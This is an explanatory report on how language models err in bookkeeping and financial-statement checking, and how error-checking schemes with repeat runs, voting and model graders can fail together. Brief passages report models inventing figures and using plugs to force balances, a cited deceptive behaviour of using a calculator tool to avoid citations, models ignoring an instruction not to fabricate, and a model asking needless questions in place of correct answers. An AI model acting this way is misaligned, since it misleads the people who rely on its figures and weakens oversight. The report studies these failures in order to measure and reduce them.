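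These are procedural errors, because the figures are real but answer a different question. The three models were fairly old, but four of the five others the researchers tested did no better, giving 99 to 113 wrong answers out of 126. The fifth, GPT-6.1 Sol, gave 38 wrong answers and mostly pointed out the gap or asked the user a question.

Models can also fill a gap with an assumption. Yadav and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro calculate how much an investor would receive from selling fund units, which depended on whether the investor lived in India. When they removed this fact, the model gave the figure for a resident in all 20 runs and never mentioned the missing information. They chose this model because it had failed in preliminary tests, so the result shows how the error happens but doesn't measure how common it is. *RealFin* (2026) similarly found that when necessary information was removed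 from finance exam questions, general-purpose models often chose an answer without a clear basis for it.

### The Apple spreadsheets

In ordinary work, a figure may exist but not be in the material the model receives. Feldman's *Ranking the Best AI Tools for Financial Modeling (2026)* describes a test by Wall Street Prep, a company that trains financial analysts. Four AI tools had to build a spreadsheet of Apple's three main financial statements, with three years of past results and four years of forecasts. The prompt listed Apple's latest 10-K and a press release as sources, but the tools had to find both documents themselves.

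Feldman writes that Shortcut v7.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 "hallucinated significant portions of historical data". Microsoft Copilot, running GPT-5, and ChatGPT 5.2 were more accurate. On a ten-point scale for historical data, assumptions and sourcing, where a weak junior analyst typically scores 6, Copilot scored 8, ChatGPT 7, Shortcut 5 and Claude 3.

The errors were hard to spot because the wrong line items still added up to the correct subtotals. Isolated copying errors would rarely do that. The tools may have made up line items to fit a subtotal they had found, or moved part of one real item into another, which would be a procedural error. We can't tell how many figures were invented without tracing each one.

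Wall Street Prep also gave the tools a second attempt. Shortcut then made almost no mistakes with the historical data, while Claude still produced some wrong figures, but fewer than before. The testers had pointed out some errors beforehand, so the improvement doesn't show that the first errors were random. Feldman adds that the tools used plugs to balance their forecasts without properly connecting the three statements. A forecast built this way balances even if its cash flows are wrong.

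Feldman recommends giving the tools the source files instead of relying on them to find the data. The test didn't include a second run of the four tools with the files supplied, so it doesn't measure how much this would help. The advice is consistent with the previous section's finding that hallucinations stayed below 2% when a model had the filing.

### Blanks, suspense accounts and source references

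The simplest remedy is to let the model leave a figure blank. The models in Nandula's test could answer "not found", and did so in 93% of the cases where they should have. In the Mexican regulation test described earlier, the instructions required an answer, and models declined only 9% of the time. The tests used different models and questions, so this comparison is only rough evidence that allowing a blank helps.

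Totals should also show when a figure they depend on is missing. *DUET* (2026), which describes AI agents that solve and grade tasks, tells agents working in spreadsheets to label any assumption and either leave such totals blank or mark them as unavailable. If an agent enters zero for an unknown cost, the total looks like a real result. These rules are sensible, but the AccountingBench models eventually ignored a similar instruction not to make things up, so a written rule may not be enough. A check outside the model's control would also help.

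A model that is allowed to withhold an answer can do so too often. Yadav and colleagues told one model, gpt-oss-20b, to compare what the question asked for with what each field measured before answering. On questions with a single vague figure, wrong answers fell from 38 to 9 out of 53. But the model asked the user a question in 33 cases, up from 1, and its plainly correct answers fell from 11 to none. Even when the data were clearly labelled, it needlessly asked a question in 21 of 53 cases. *RealFin* also warns that a model may choose "none of the above" because it is a safe option, without recognising what is missing. When a model leaves an entry blank, it should therefore name the missing record.

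When accounts won't balance, bookkeepers can use a suspense account, which holds items until they can explain them. In the bank example, the model would debit suspense by 89.90 and credit the bank account by the same amount. The bank balance would then agree with the statement, just as it does with the plug, but the 89.90 would remain visible as an open item. When someone finds the software row, they debit software and credit suspense, which brings the suspense account back to zero.

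There seems to be no direct evidence that giving language models a suspense account reduces false entries. It may help because the model can finish the task without claiming to know what the money was for. The models in *FinBalance* had a comparable option, a field for reporting contradictions, and usually used it. A model could still put every difficult item in the suspense account, much as gpt-oss-20b asked too many questions, so someone has to review the account before closing the month.

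Requiring a source for every figure makes errors easier to trace, but it is weaker protection than it seems. When the figure was absent, Nandula's models gave only 82 responses other than "not found", but 73 of these passed every check, as noted in the previous section. The requirement may have discouraged other wrong answers, but the test had no version without the requirement for comparison.

Stronger instructions to cite sources don't seem to help much either. In *FinBalance*, 52% of Gemini 3 Flash's journal entries with the right account and amount cited the wrong documents. Emphasising citations in the instructions lowered this by only 1.4 percentage points, while removing the irrelevant documents lowered it by 26.4. Models may also get around the requirement. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking* lists "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations" among the deceptive behaviours that earlier research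 had found in GPT-5.1 Thinking.

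## How well do language models find errors in financial statements?

Companies can also use a language model as a checker, to test figures that another model or a person (the preparer) produced. In tests on financial statements, models often notice that something is wrong, but many also flag correct statements. Models are less reliable at finding which figure is wrong, and knowing where the error is doesn't always help them correct it.

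### One error at a time

In *FINVERBENCH*, Panda (2026) measured both missed errors and false alarms. Panda took the tagged figures from the annual reports of 43 large American companies and arranged them as an income statement, a balance sheet (what the company owns and owes) and a cash flow statement. These statements were abridged, averaging 37 line items for the current year, because the standard tags Panda used cover only some of the lines in a real filing.

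A program then made 1,942 faulty copies, each with one seeded error (a known mistake planted in test data). In each copy, it raised or lowered one figure by 0.5% to 20%. Some changes broke a sum within a statement. Others made two statements inconsistent, for example on net income, or altered a figure for the previous year. In 119 copies, the changed figure didn't appear in the text that a model would receive, so Panda left these out when scoring models.

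Fourteen models judged the same 105 sets of statements, 43 correct and 62 with errors. Each model saw each set once and followed a checklist of sums to try. A checker's recall is the share of real errors that it flags, and its false alarm rate is the share of correct records that it flags.

| Checker | Errors found (of 62) | Clean statements flagged (of 43) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62 (100%) | 0 (0%) |
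| Gemma 3 27B | 31 (50.0%) | 9 (20.9%) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 41 (66.1%) | 22 (51.2%) |
| Qwen 3 235B | 58 (93.5%) | 32 (74.4%) |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54 (87.1%) | 36 (83.7%) |
| DeepSeek R1 | 61 (98.4%) | 41 (95.3%) |
| GPT-4.1 | 62 (100%) | 41 (95.3%) |
| MiniMax M2.5, DeepSeek V3.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and GPT-5.2, 5.4 and 5.5 (each) | 62 (100%) | 43 (100%) |
| Program with 15 fixed rules | 32 (51.6%) | 0 (0%) |

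Nine of the fourteen models flagged 95–100% of the clean statements. Seven of them flagged every statement, clean or faulty, so their perfect recall is no evidence that they can recognise an error. Llama 4 Scout did little better, since it flagged clean statements almost as often as faulty ones.

This problem is hidden by F1, a common summary score that combines recall with precision, the share of flags that are right. On this test, a model that flags everything gets an F1 of 74.3%, while Gemma 3 27B gets 60.8%, even though its flags carry some information.

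Newer models were not better. Claude Sonnet 4 raised no false alarms, while two later models from the same company flagged every clean statement. Panda ran the models through different software and with different settings, so the model version may not explain the difference. The tests date from March and May 2026, and the published results don't cover models released since.

### Correct sums and missing lines

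Panda read GPT-4.1's explanations for its 41 false alarms. In 39 of them, the model's arithmetic was right and it had found a real difference, but only because the abridged statement left out some lines.

GPT-4.1 added Cisco's cash, receivables and inventory and got $18.2 billion. Total current assets on the statement were $35.0 billion, so the model reported an inconsistency. The other $16.8 billion was in current assets that the abridged statement left out, such as prepaid expenses. The model also subtracted tax from Amazon's pre-tax income and got $60.9 billion, compared with a reported net income of $77.7 billion. The lines missing from that statement included Amazon's share of the profits of companies it partly owns.

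GPT-4.1 accepted only two clean statements, those of UPS and Berkshire Hathaway. It used the same method on these as on the others, but their visible lines came close to adding up.

These false alarms are procedural errors by the checker, and Panda points out that a calculator would not have helped. In the law firm's reconciliation described earlier, the model made the opposite mistake by concluding from two matching balances that nothing was missing. In both cases, the model did not account for what the records left out.

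### How much the instructions contributed

The checklist may have caused many of the false alarms. It called for checking whether cash, receivables and inventory equal total current assets, and whether current assets plus property and equipment equal total assets. Neither equation holds for most large companies, which also have assets such as prepaid expenses and goodwill. A model that applied the checklist literally would flag nearly all of their statements.

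Panda acknowledges this and doesn't claim that the false alarm rates would hold under other instructions. Panda also wrote a second version, which tells models not to assume that the visible lines account for the full total, but hasn't compared the models on it. MiniMax M2.5 flagged every clean statement even without the checklist, but that doesn't show how the other thirteen models would behave without it.

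Wording had a large effect in a different setting. *Audit Without Verification* (2026) tested auditor models that review work passed along a chain of AI agents. In one run, the instructions stated that someone had introduced a defect. When the work was flawless and no agent had reported a problem, the auditors accepted this false claim 62.3% of the time for one set of agents and 83.3% for the other. With neutral instructions, they raised no false alarms in 7,996 such cases, but they reported a defect in only about 40% of the cases that had one. Panda's instructions never claimed that an error existed, and even told models to flag only genuine errors, so this experiment supports only the general point that wording matters.

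### What rounding revealed

Claude Sonnet 4's perfect score came partly from a flaw in how the program inserted errors. Raising $532 million by 0.5% gives $534.66 million, in a statement that otherwise uses whole millions. A checker can notice the ".66" without checking any sums, and some of the model's explanations mentioned such decimals.

Panda rounded the seeded figures to match the rest of each statement and repeated the test. Claude Sonnet 4 then found 49 of the 62 errors, a recall of 79.0%, still with no false alarms. Recall fell from 93.5% to 83.9% for Qwen 3 235B and stayed at 66.1% for Llama 4 Maverick. Panda didn't report rounded results for the other eleven models.

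The 79% is more realistic than the perfect score, but it could still be too low or too high. It could be too low because the instructions told models to ignore differences of one rounding unit, so the model may have been following them when it missed a very small error. It could be too high because the model may have remembered some of the real figures from published filings. A model that remembered them would flag the faulty statements and accept the clean ones, which contain the real figures, so Panda seems wrong to argue that memory would also have caused false alarms on the clean statements. Still, memory is unlikely to explain the whole result. Nearly all of the statements come from fiscal years 2024 to 2026, and the version of Claude Sonnet 4 that Panda tested dates from May 2025, so it can't have seen the latest filings.

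### A program with fixed rules

Panda also wrote an ordinary program that checks 15 accounting relationships. For example, assets must equal liabilities plus equity, and net income must be the same on the income statement and the cash flow statement. On all 1,942 faulty versions, the program had a recall of 52.8% and raised no false alarms.

The program's success depended on which figure had changed. It caught every error that broke a link between two statements, but only 31% of those that broke a sum within one statement and 14% of those involving the previous year. It caught even a 0.5% change in a figure that a rule covered, but missed a 20% change in one that no rule covered. When Panda allowed differences of up to 5%, recall fell to 21.5%.

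There were no false alarms because Panda chose rules that held exactly for the clean statements, after dropping companies with inconsistent data and calculating some missing totals from other figures. Real filings may not fit these rules as closely.

When Panda extended the program to 30 rules, recall rose to 100%, but so did the false alarm rate. One rule that fails on abridged data treats spending on buildings and equipment as all of a company's investment cash flow. Companies also buy and sell businesses and securities, so the two figures can differ by more than 1,000%. The longer list of rules caused the same problem as the models' reading of the checklist, because both treated a partial list of items as complete. Additional rules help only if they hold for the records the program receives.

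### How many flags would be right?

When few statements contain errors, most of a model's alarms can be false even if its false alarm rate sounds low. Suppose a company checks 1,000 statements and 20 of them contain an error.

| Checker | Errors found (of 20) | Correct statements flagged (of 980) | Flags that are right |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 79% recall, no false alarms | 16 | 0 | 100% |
| 79% recall, 8.2% false alarm rate | 16 | 80 | 16% |
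| Flags everything | 20 | 980 | 2% |
| 15 fixed rules, no false alarms | 11 | 0 | 100% |

The first two rows both describe Claude Sonnet 4 on the rounded statements. It flagged none of the 43 clean statements, but that sample is too small to rule out a false alarm rate as high as 8.2%, the upper end of Panda's 95% confidence interval. A checker with that rate would still flag none of 43 clean statements about 2.5% of the time. We therefore can't tell from this test whether nearly all of the model's flags would be right or only about one in six.

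Even the worse case could save work, whereas a model that flags every statement saves none. A reviewer would examine 96 statements instead of 1,000 and find 16 of the 20 errors. The other four would be in statements that the checker had passed.

The false alarm rate would have to be about 1.6% or lower for at least half of the flags to be right, since 1.6% of 980 is about 16. To show a rate that low by Panda's statistical method, a checker would have to pass about 235 clean statements without a false alarm.

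When errors are more common, a larger share of the checker's flags are right. If 200 of the 1,000 statements are wrong, the same checker finds 158 of them and misses 42. It also wrongly flags about 66 correct statements, so 71% of its flags are right. The error rate may be closer to this when a model prepares the accounts, because the best models completed few accounting tasks without a mistake in the tests described earlier.

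These calculations assume that real errors are as easy to find as the seeded ones. Panda seeded a single change in each statement, whereas someone who deliberately inflates revenue may adjust the costs to match. Recall could also be lower if the checker tends to make the same mistakes as the preparer.

### Errors in longer documents

He, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?*, tested models on longer and more varied material. Their benchmark, FinED-Bench, contains 4,123 errors across 973 mostly Chinese documents, including research reports, tender announcements and insurance contracts. They left out balance sheets and income statements because checking those often requires the underlying records. A model gets credit only if it identifies both the faulty sentence and the type of error.

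The best model was GPT-4o, with an F1 of 48.34%. It found 67% of the errors, but only 38% of its flags were right. The researchers also gave 100 of the documents to two second-year finance students, who scored 63.63%. GPT-4o found 57% of the hardest group of errors, those that require reasoning across the document, while the students found 44%. But 85% of the students' flags in this group were right, compared with 28% of GPT-4o's.

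Some of GPT-4o's wrong flags pointed to a real error but misclassified it. For example, it flagged "square meters per day" as a measure of waste incineration, but labeled it a formatting error instead of a wrong unit. Others were false alarms, such as flagging "2025" as an impossible date in a sentence about that year's first-quarter report. GPT-4o did especially badly on calculation errors, such as a total that doesn't match its parts. It found 22% of these, and only about 6% of its flags for them were right.

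GPT-4o may also have had an advantage, because the researchers used it to write the errors and help filter them before human experts reviewed the results. They ran GPT-4o in May 2025, and the only newer leading model they report is GPT-5, which they tested on a small English set of 56 documents with 198 errors. GPT-5 found half of the errors, and 57% of its flags were correct, for an F1 of 53.38%. GPT-4o has no score on the English set, so the two models can't be compared directly. Qwen3-14B scored about the same on both sets (43.15% and 44.52%), which suggests that the sets are similarly difficult.

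Models seem to do much worse on longer documents. The best F1 for any model was close to 60% on short research reports but below 10% on bond prospectuses, which are among the longest documents. The two types also differ in content, so length may not explain the whole gap.

He and colleagues further trained a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, on about 18,000 passages, roughly half of them with errors inserted on purpose, which raised its F1 from 43.15% to 53.85%. They made the training errors in much the same way as the test errors, so the gain may be smaller on mistakes people make in practice.

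*On Finding Inconsistencies in Documents* (Lovering, Ebner and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger test, in English, of eleven models including GPT-5. The test used 375 documents, mostly financial and economic reports, with a median length of about 35,000 tokens. A financial expert inserted an inconsistency into each one. In one example, the text gives a town's free cash as $32,813,163, while the table below it has $38,813,163. GPT-5 found 64% of the inserted inconsistencies, more than any other model, and results got worse as documents became longer.

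GPT-5 listed an average of 3.2 inconsistencies per document, although the experts had inserted only one, and many of the others were genuine. According to Kensho's *Can LLMs be trusted to automatically detect inconsistencies within documents?*, a summary from the researchers' employer, GPT-5 found about one previously unnoticed inconsistency per financial document. In a separate set of 50 research papers, the researchers judged 136 of GPT-5's 196 suggestions to be real mistakes that the papers' authors had missed. A test that counts everything except the inserted errors as a false alarm can therefore make a checker look worse than it is. This matters less for Panda's clean statements, because a program had confirmed their main relationships and GPT-4.1's explanations show that its flags there were mistaken.

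### From detecting an error to correcting it

A checker detects an error when it recognises that something is wrong, locates it by identifying the wrong figure, and corrects it by supplying the right one. Suppose the bank statement from the first section showed wages of 2,450.00 instead of 2,400.00. The rows would then give a closing balance of 9,215.10, but the statement would still show 9,265.10. The 50.00 difference shows that there is an error but not where it is, since any of the six rows or either balance could be wrong. A payroll record would show that the error is in the wages.

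Locating errors was harder than detecting them even for Panda's program, which identified which figure was wrong in 62.6% of the errors it caught. If assets don't equal liabilities plus equity, the mismatch alone doesn't show which of the three is wrong.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Financial Statement Audits with Large Language Models*, the research behind the AuditBench benchmark, scored each stage separately. They collected 371 statements from large companies and had GPT-4 generate transactions to go with them. GPT-4 also inserted the errors, which were missing rows, extra rows, wrong amounts and items in the wrong category, such as a debt to suppliers listed as an asset. The models they tested, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, are both old by now, and the study has no results for newer ones. Their scores on 150 statements with a single error were:

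| Stage | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Detected that the statement was wrong | 100% | 100% |
| Identified the type of error | 76.4% | 89.9% |
| Located the wrong entry | 41.8% | 73.7% |
| Ranked the relevant accounting standard first | 13.7% | 26.2% |
| Succeeded at every stage | 2.5% | 4.1% |

Unlike GPT-4.1 in Panda's test, neither model flagged any correct statements as wrong. One likely reason is that these models also received the transactions behind each statement, so they had less need to guess why a total didn't match the visible lines. The errors may also have been easy to notice, since even GPT-3.5-turbo detected all of them.

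The 4.1% counts only the cases in which GPT-4 succeeded at every stage, which also required citing the right standard, explaining the problem and reproducing the corrected table almost exactly. It is therefore not the rate at which GPT-4 corrected errors. The researchers scored the revised tables by how closely their text matched the right version, and GPT-4 averaged 0.783 out of 1. A single error leaves most of a table unchanged, so this score doesn't measure how often GPT-4 fixed the incorrect figure.

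More recent work also finds that locating errors is difficult. In *FinRule-Bench*, Malarkkan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) seeded violations of accounting rules in statements from 2024 annual reports. Models did well at judging whether a statement followed one given rule. They did much worse at picking the broken rule from a list or finding several violations at once, mostly because they missed some violations or attributed them to the wrong record. In *SEC-FinTables*, Ke, Wu and colleagues (2026) split the detection of mismatched totals and similar inconsistencies into smaller tasks, using 103,395 real and altered tables. The proprietary and open models they tested showed "only partial competence".

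A language model may mishandle an error even when the error is marked. *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables* (2026) compared models' answers to questions about 154 faulty tables when the models were given the original table, the table with its errors marked, or the table with its errors repaired. Marking the errors made only a small and uncertain difference to accuracy. Repairing them helped much more, at least when the models could use code.

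Even when a cell is marked, the model must still decide whether to ignore the value, recalculate it or look it up elsewhere. In the wages example, it can calculate the right amount from the other rows and the two balances, as long as nothing else is wrong. In an abridged statement, where unlisted items also contribute to the totals, the correct value usually has to come from another record. Without that record, a model that must supply a correction could enter whatever amount makes the totals agree, which would be another plug entry.

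## Why can redoing the work miss the same mistake?

A company can check a figure by having the same model or a second one redo the task from the same inputs, then comparing the answers. This repeat check works well against random slips, because two unrelated slips rarely produce the same amount. It fails when the checker makes the same mistake as the preparer. If both add the supplier's refund to spending when they should subtract it, both report 5,564.90 and the wrong figure passes.

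### How many errors get through

Suppose the preparer gets a share p of figures wrong, and the checker gives the same wrong answer for each of those figures with probability c. The share of all figures that are wrong and still pass is then p × c.

Suppose the original work gets 10% of figures wrong (p), and the checker independently gets 10% wrong. The checker then repeats at most 10% of the original errors (c), so at most 1% of all figures are undetected errors. The true share would usually be lower, since two independent errors seldom give the same amount. If the checker instead repeats 60% of the original errors, 6% of all figures are undetected errors.

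The table shows what happens to 1,000 figures when the preparer and checker each get 100 wrong. It assumes that whenever both get the same figure wrong, they give the same wrong answer.

| c | Wrong figures that pass | Wrong figures flagged | Correct figures flagged | Answers that agree |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% (independent errors) | 10 | 90 | 90 | 82.0% |
| 33% | 33 | 67 | 67 | 86.6% |
| 60% | 60 | 40 | 40 | 92.0% |
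| 100% | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100.0% |

The two agree more often as the check gets worse. A company that chose its checker by agreement rate would pick the one in the last row, which catches no mistakes.

### What the preparer and checker share

On the bank statement, where the correct answer is 4,934.90, a preparer and checker could make the same mistake for several reasons:

| What they share | Example of a shared mistake | Both report |
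|---|---|---:|
| Inputs | The conversion software lost the row for the software payment | 4,845.00 |
| Instructions | Both take "spending" to mean spending before refunds | 5,249.90 |
| Training data | Both treat the refund as income, as they would most receipts | 5,249.90 |
| The model | The same model misreads 1,260 as 1,620 both times | 5,294.90 |
| The preparer's answer | The checker reads the preparer's working, sees that it adds up and accepts it | 5,564.90 |

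A different model might avoid the fourth mistake, but no model can include a row it never received. The last mistake is easier to prevent, because the checker can finish its work before seeing the preparer's answer. In the experiment described earlier, Claude 3.5 Haiku worked backwards from an answer the user had suggested, and a checker that sees the preparer's total could do the same.

Models from different companies made the same mistakes in APEX-Accounting. Benchek and colleagues describe a task about a new tenant in which Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both reported the area of the new lease as the total for the whole company. In another task, a manufacturer moved goods from work in progress to finished stock. GPT-5.6 Sol and Muse Spark 1.1 used the same source of actual costs and posted the same kind of wrong cost variance (the difference between expected and actual cost).

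A repeat check with either pair could have missed the error. Searching the records for each figure might also have missed it, since the lease's area was a real figure and the variance came from a real source. These are two of 74 labelled failures, and the study doesn't measure how often different models gave the same wrong answer.

### Separately written programs that fail together

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. To make critical software more reliable, some proposed having separate teams write the same program and using the majority result. This approach assumes that the teams' programs fail independently.

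In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program, from the same specification, to decide whether radar reflections came from a threatening object. They were told not to discuss the task with each other. Each program had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million random inputs.

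Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. But on 1,255 inputs, at least two programs failed. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that independent failures would have produced about 127 such cases. On two inputs, eight programs failed.

More than one student made the same mistake when checking whether three points lie on a straight line. If they do, the angle at one point between the other two is either 0 or 180 degrees, and these students handled only one of those cases. The mistake made one program fail on 231 inputs, including all 37 on which it made another program fail. Knight and Leveson blame a poor grasp of geometry. They doubt that unclear instructions caused the shared mistakes, because they had already corrected the specification after an earlier experiment. They also warn that the result might not hold for other programs,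 and that it doesn't make multiple versions useless.

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus gave the same specification to AI agents (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026). They used 23 models, five agent systems and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed the initial tests. Over a million inputs, at least two programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 times expected if the programs had failed independently.

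Most of the shared failures came from two similar conditions in the specification, which required the programs to find the smallest circle containing three points. Many programs instead calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger. Using a different agent system helped only a little. When both programs in a pair had failures, they failed on exactly the same inputs in 34 of 52 pairs from the same system (65%) and 87 of 158 pairs from different systems (55%).

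Both experiments count failures on the same input, which isn't quite what c measures. Each program produced 241 results per test, so two programs could fail the same test by getting different results wrong. Still, an agent that writes code to total a ledger is in a similar position to these programmers, and a second agent could easily choose the same wrong rows.

### How often language models share errors

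*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. On HELM, a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choices among the three wrong options would match 33% of the time. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and usually ten options per question, wrong answers matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

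The 60% is not an estimate of c. It covers only questions that both models got wrong, whereas c covers everything the preparer got wrong, including cases where the checker was right. To get c, we have to multiply two shares:

c = (share of the preparer's errors on which the checker also errs) × (share of those on which their answers match)

If the checker errs on half of the figures that the preparer got wrong, and gives the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, c is 30%.

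Kim and colleagues also report that, among HELM questions that at least one of two models got wrong, both gave the same wrong answer about 24% of the time. If the two models are equally accurate, c = 2a/(1 + a/r), where a is this 24% and r is the 60%. That gives a rough estimate of 34% for c.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, approach the question through the correlation between two models' errors, ρ. It is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the models always err together. The researchers had 15 open models judge whether statements such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" were true. With only two possible verdicts, two models that are both wrong always agree. If both have the error rate p, the researchers' formula for accepting the same false statement reduces to:

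c = p + ρ(1 − p)

The models' answers had a measured ρ of about 0.25. With p at 10%, c would be 32.5%, and about 3.3% of figures would contain undetected errors. That is roughly three times the rate for independent errors, but much less than the 6% in the earlier example.

Neither estimate comes from accounting work. There, c could be lower, because a ledger total can be wrong in millions of ways, so models are less likely to match by chance than on a multiple-choice question with few wrong answers. It could also be higher, because two models that misunderstand the same rule will often get the same wrong total to the cent.

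### Does a different or better model help?

Using a checker from another company seems to help only slightly. When two models on HELM both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer only about 2 percentage points more often if they came from the same company, after adjusting for accuracy. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, for example, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them.

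Gorbett and colleagues found a larger difference in correlation when they read the models' judgments from their internal activity. With one method, ρ was 0.36 for pairs of models from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. But the share of false statements that both models accepted was only slightly lower for different-family pairs, at 8.9% compared with 9.8%. With a second method, it was slightly higher for different-family pairs, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%.

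Their formula shows why accuracy can matter more than variety. If each model errs on 10% of figures, lowering ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces undetected errors from 4.2% to 3.3%. If ρ stays at 0.36 but each model errs on only 5% of figures, undetected errors fall to 2.0%.

More accurate models tend to make more similar mistakes. Kim and colleagues found this on both leaderboards. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found it among 130 models when they compared each one with similarly accurate models from other developers, using a measure that adjusts for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. But even if ρ rose to 0.6, two models that each have a 5% error rate would leave undetected errors in about 3.1% of figures, slightly less than the less accurate pair with a ρ of 0.26. A more accurate pair therefore usually leaves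 fewer undetected errors, but a larger share of the errors it makes may pass the check.

### Models that grade similar models

A checker can also read the preparer's answer and decide whether it is right. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade answers from 39 models without an answer key. All nine gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers accounted for those models' accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the small Qwen model had scored lower on multiple-choice versions of the questions (41%, compared with 51% for the Llama model).

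This is a correlation, so it doesn't prove that similarity caused the generous grades. Kim and colleagues show one way similar models can get generous grades without favouritism. They ran a repeat check, using one model's answers as the key for marking the others. This overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because a wrong answer counted as right whenever the marker had made the same mistake. It also understated the accuracy of models better than the marker.

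Some evidence comes from finance as well. In *Natural Language Inference as a Judge* (2025), Wu, Yuan and colleagues had three small models classify 100 credit applicants and explain their decisions. Two of the researchers labelled the 1,872 reasons the models gave. They found 72 with factual errors and 329 with causal errors, in which the model presented something that counted against an applicant as a point in their favour, or the reverse.

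The researchers then asked models whether each reason followed from the applicant's data and supported the decision. In some cases, models were more likely to accept faulty reasons from models in their own family than from others. Further training on labelled examples reduced this bias. The researchers report the bias's statistical significance but not its size, so we can't tell how many more errors it would let through. The sample of applicants was also small, and the researchers left the Llama models out of this comparison because they could barely tell good reasons from bad ones before the extra training.

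Accuracy depended heavily on the type of error. GPT-4o, the strongest model tested, had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on faulty and sound reasons) of 76% for factual errors but only 51% for causal errors, where guessing would give 50%. Causal errors resemble adding a refund to spending instead of subtracting it, because in both cases the model applies a real fact in the wrong direction.

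Benchek and colleagues tested whether their grading model, DeepSeek-v4-Flash, favoured its own work by having it attempt the APEX-Accounting tasks and grade its own answers. It gave itself 37.1%, about the same as the seventh-ranked of the nine models, which they take as a sign that it didn't noticeably favour itself. The evidence is weak because no other model graded the same answers. The grading criteria also often stated the correct amount, so the grader had less opportunity to repeat its own mistakes than a checker without an answer key.

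### Self-review and voting

When a model reviews its own work in the same conversation, it shares every item in the earlier table with the preparer. It may catch a slip, such as a total that doesn't match its rows. But if it used the wrong rule for what belongs in the total, it will probably use that rule again, much as GPT-4.1 repeated one mistake about abridged statements across dozens of companies.

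Majority voting can also correct an occasional mistake but not one the model makes every time. Suppose a model processes the bank statement three times and misreads the supplier payment once. It reports 4,934.90 twice and 5,294.90 once, so the vote gives the right answer. But if it ignores the refund every time, it reports 5,249.90 three times, and the vote gives the wrong answer.

Suppose a model gets 10% of figures wrong on each run: 6% of figures because of misunderstandings that recur every time, and 4% because of random slips. A majority vote across three runs removes nearly all of the slips, leaving at most about 0.5% of figures wrong for that reason, but the 6% remain wrong. Voting can also increase errors on tasks that a model usually gets wrong. If each run independently has a 60% chance of giving the same wrong answer and is otherwise right, a majority of three is wrong 65% of the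 time.

More voters help only up to a point. *Hidden Clones* (2026), a study of models that handle images and text, uses a standard formula for how many independent votes a group is worth:

independent votes = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With nine models and a ρ of 0.25, the group is worth three independent votes, and adding more models cannot raise this above four. Gorbett and colleagues cite a 2026 result by Kohli in which nine leading models used as judges provided about as much information as two independent votes.

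*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves a related limit on majority voting. In its model, a shared factor, such as a misleading question, can make every voter more likely to err. When that factor is strong enough, most voters are wrong, no matter how many there are. If each voter errs 10% of the time and their errors have a correlation of about 0.25, the majority is wrong about 3.5% of the time under the paper's formula, even with unlimited voters.

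Published results range from clear gains to losses. Ron and colleagues tested every group of three from their 48 programs and found that a majority vote cut the average number of failures per million inputs from 387 for a single program to 131. Most of this gain came from outvoting one very poor program, which failed 10,469 times, while the other 47 averaged about 173 failures each. No group failed more than 419 times, so voting protected well against an unusually bad program, but it often kept the mistakes that programs shared.

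In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

Voting also had mixed results when Benchek and colleagues compared possible graders for APEX-Accounting. A vote among three open models agreed with the human experts 98.1% of the time, compared with 97.1% for the best of the three alone. A vote among seven graders based on closed models agreed 96.9% of the time, slightly less than the best of the seven alone, at 97.0%. Those seven graders used only four models, some run at two reasoning levels. All seven also accepted wrong answers more often than they rejected right ones, so their errors were less likely to cancel out.

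Choosing voting models that differ from one another can help a little. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared groups selected for diversity with other groups of similar ability. The diverse groups gave fewer wrong answers on all ten tests. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, they gave 9.0 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 9.9 for the other groups. The largest reduction was 4.3 per 100, on the very difficult Humanity's Last Exam, but the diverse groups also left 5.5 more questions per 100 unanswered on that test and gave slightly fewer correct answers.

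### When repetition is useful

Redoing the work is easy to set up because it requires no new evidence and nobody has to work out which accounting rule applies. It can also be cheap. When Benchek and colleagues allowed up to $50 per task, Claude Fable 5 cost $32.36 per attempt on average and Muse Spark 1.1 cost $5.25, although their scores were within four percentage points of each other. A company could use the cheaper model for the second attempt.

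Redoing the work is particularly good at exposing unstable answers, including many guesses. When GPT-5 answered short factual questions twice in the experiment described earlier, the share of wrong answers it repeated, c, was about 32%, even though the preparer and checker were the same model. For a misunderstood accounting rule, c would probably be higher.

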